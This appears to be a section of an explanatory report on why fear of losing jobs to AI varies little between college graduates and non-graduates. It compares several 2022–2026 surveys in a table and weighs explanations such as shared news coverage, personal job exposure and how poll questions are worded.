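Non-graduates could also reasonably fear competition from graduates displaced by AI. If AI put 5% of the 68.9 million graduates in the labor force out of work and half of those looked for jobs that don't need a degree, that would add about 1.7 million job seekers. Only 3 million non-graduates were unemployed in October 2026, so the number of people looking for such jobs would increase by more than half. This scenario is hypothetical, not a forecast, but it shows how AI could hurt a roofer's job prospects even if it is never used in roofing.

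Some people recommend moving into the trades. In Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, a Republican woman advised, "Learn a trade. AI will never turn a wrench." A younger man thought people should leave desk jobs for the trades. Comments like these were the most common kind among Republicans, who made them about twice as often as Democrats did. People who already work in a trade might not welcome a large number of newcomers, but no one raises that worry in the published comments.

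The worries Anthropic collected were mostly about tasks. A market researcher thought AI might replace their work, and a software developer said managers had started assigning harder work since AI arrived. But everyone in that survey used Claude, so it can't show what people who avoid AI fear. Neither set of comments is sorted by education, so they don't show whether graduates and non-graduates have different reasons.

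### What a blunt question can hide

The poll asked about anyone in the household and counted "somewhat concerned" as concern. If these choices hid a real difference between graduates and non-graduates, it should appear in polls that ask about people's own jobs, ask how likely they are to lose them, or count only strong concern.

The share of people who seem afraid depends heavily on a question's wording. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 28% of adults were worried about their own job or hours, about half the 53% who were concerned about someone in their household. The Boston Fed's 10% is lower still because it includes only people who chose one of the top two answers on a five-point scale.

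But Quinnipiac asked people about their own jobs in March and found no large gap by education. The earlier example of invented couples also suggests that most of such a gap would still show up with the household wording.

The "somewhat concerned" option may obscure a larger difference by education. In the week of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 36% of registered voters were very concerned about AI replacing them at work, according to The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), a news report on a survey of 2,585 people. Among those with a high school education or less, the share was about 40%. If they made up a third of the sample, the share among everyone else must have been about 34%. That 6-point gap is close to the 5-point gap in strong concern that Quinnipiac found among workers in March.

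Both gaps are small, and some voters may not have been thinking of their own jobs, since the question was about AI "replacing workers", according to The Center Square's chart. Still, two polls suggest that strong fear is somewhat more common among people with less education.

| Survey | What it measured | Overall | By education or type of job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golin and Rauh, spring 2022 | Average perceived chance of losing own job to automation in ten years | 36% | 56% without high school diploma, 32% with college degree |
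| Anthropic, late 2025 | Worried about job loss from AI | 64% | Nearly 10 points higher for postgraduates than for high school or less |
| Boston Fed, December 2025 | Worried about losing own job to AI | 10% | 14% with doctorate, just over 11% with professional degree |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Somewhat or very concerned about own job | 30% | 30% of graduates, 30% of non-graduates |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Very concerned about own job | About 10% | 7% of graduates, 12% of non-graduates |
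| The Center Square, June 2026 | Very concerned about AI replacing them at work | 36% | About 40% with high school or less |
| Jacobs, June–July 2026 | AI at least somewhat likely to replace own job in ten years | 37% | 40% of white-collar workers, 29% of manual and service workers |

Since ChatGPT came out, white-collar workers have been more likely than manual workers to expect AI to replace them, but people with less education have been somewhat more likely to be very concerned. This is roughly what we would expect if graduates were more likely to lose their jobs but non-graduates would be hurt more by losing theirs. But the surveys cover different people and ask different questions, and the Boston Fed's figures for the most educated workers don't fit the pattern. A poll could test the idea properly by asking the same people how likely they were to lose their job and how bad that would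 be.

### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations can be true at once. News could frighten almost everybody a little, while people's own jobs and savings could make some more afraid than others, for reasons that vary by job. The measurement explanation partly competes with the others, because the larger any difference in fear between education groups that the poll question hid, the less evenness there is to explain.

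Shared news is probably the main reason fear is so widespread. Workers in the less exposed half of occupations put their risk at 16%, compared with 21% in the more exposed half. Some of that 16% may be guesswork, since many people find it hard to put a percentage on an unlikely event. But if fear depended mainly on a person's own exposure, it would differ more between the two halves.

Cashiers are more afraid than electricians, so people's own jobs clearly matter too. These differences largely average out within each education group, because graduates include both developers and lawyers, and non-graduates include both secretaries and plumbers. Offsetting risks may account for some of what remains, especially the fear among clerical workers, but the effect of savings is mostly a guess. The idea that graduates and non-graduates fear different things is plausible for service workers but has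 hardly any direct evidence. Measurement problems could well mask a difference of 5 or 6 points in strong fear, but are unlikely to mask a gap in overall fear as large as the gap in AI use.

A wave of layoffs among office clerks would help distinguish between the two leading explanations. If fear depends mainly on risk and resources, it should rise most among clerical workers, and non-graduates should become more afraid than graduates. If fear comes mainly from the news, it should also rise among lawyers and electricians.
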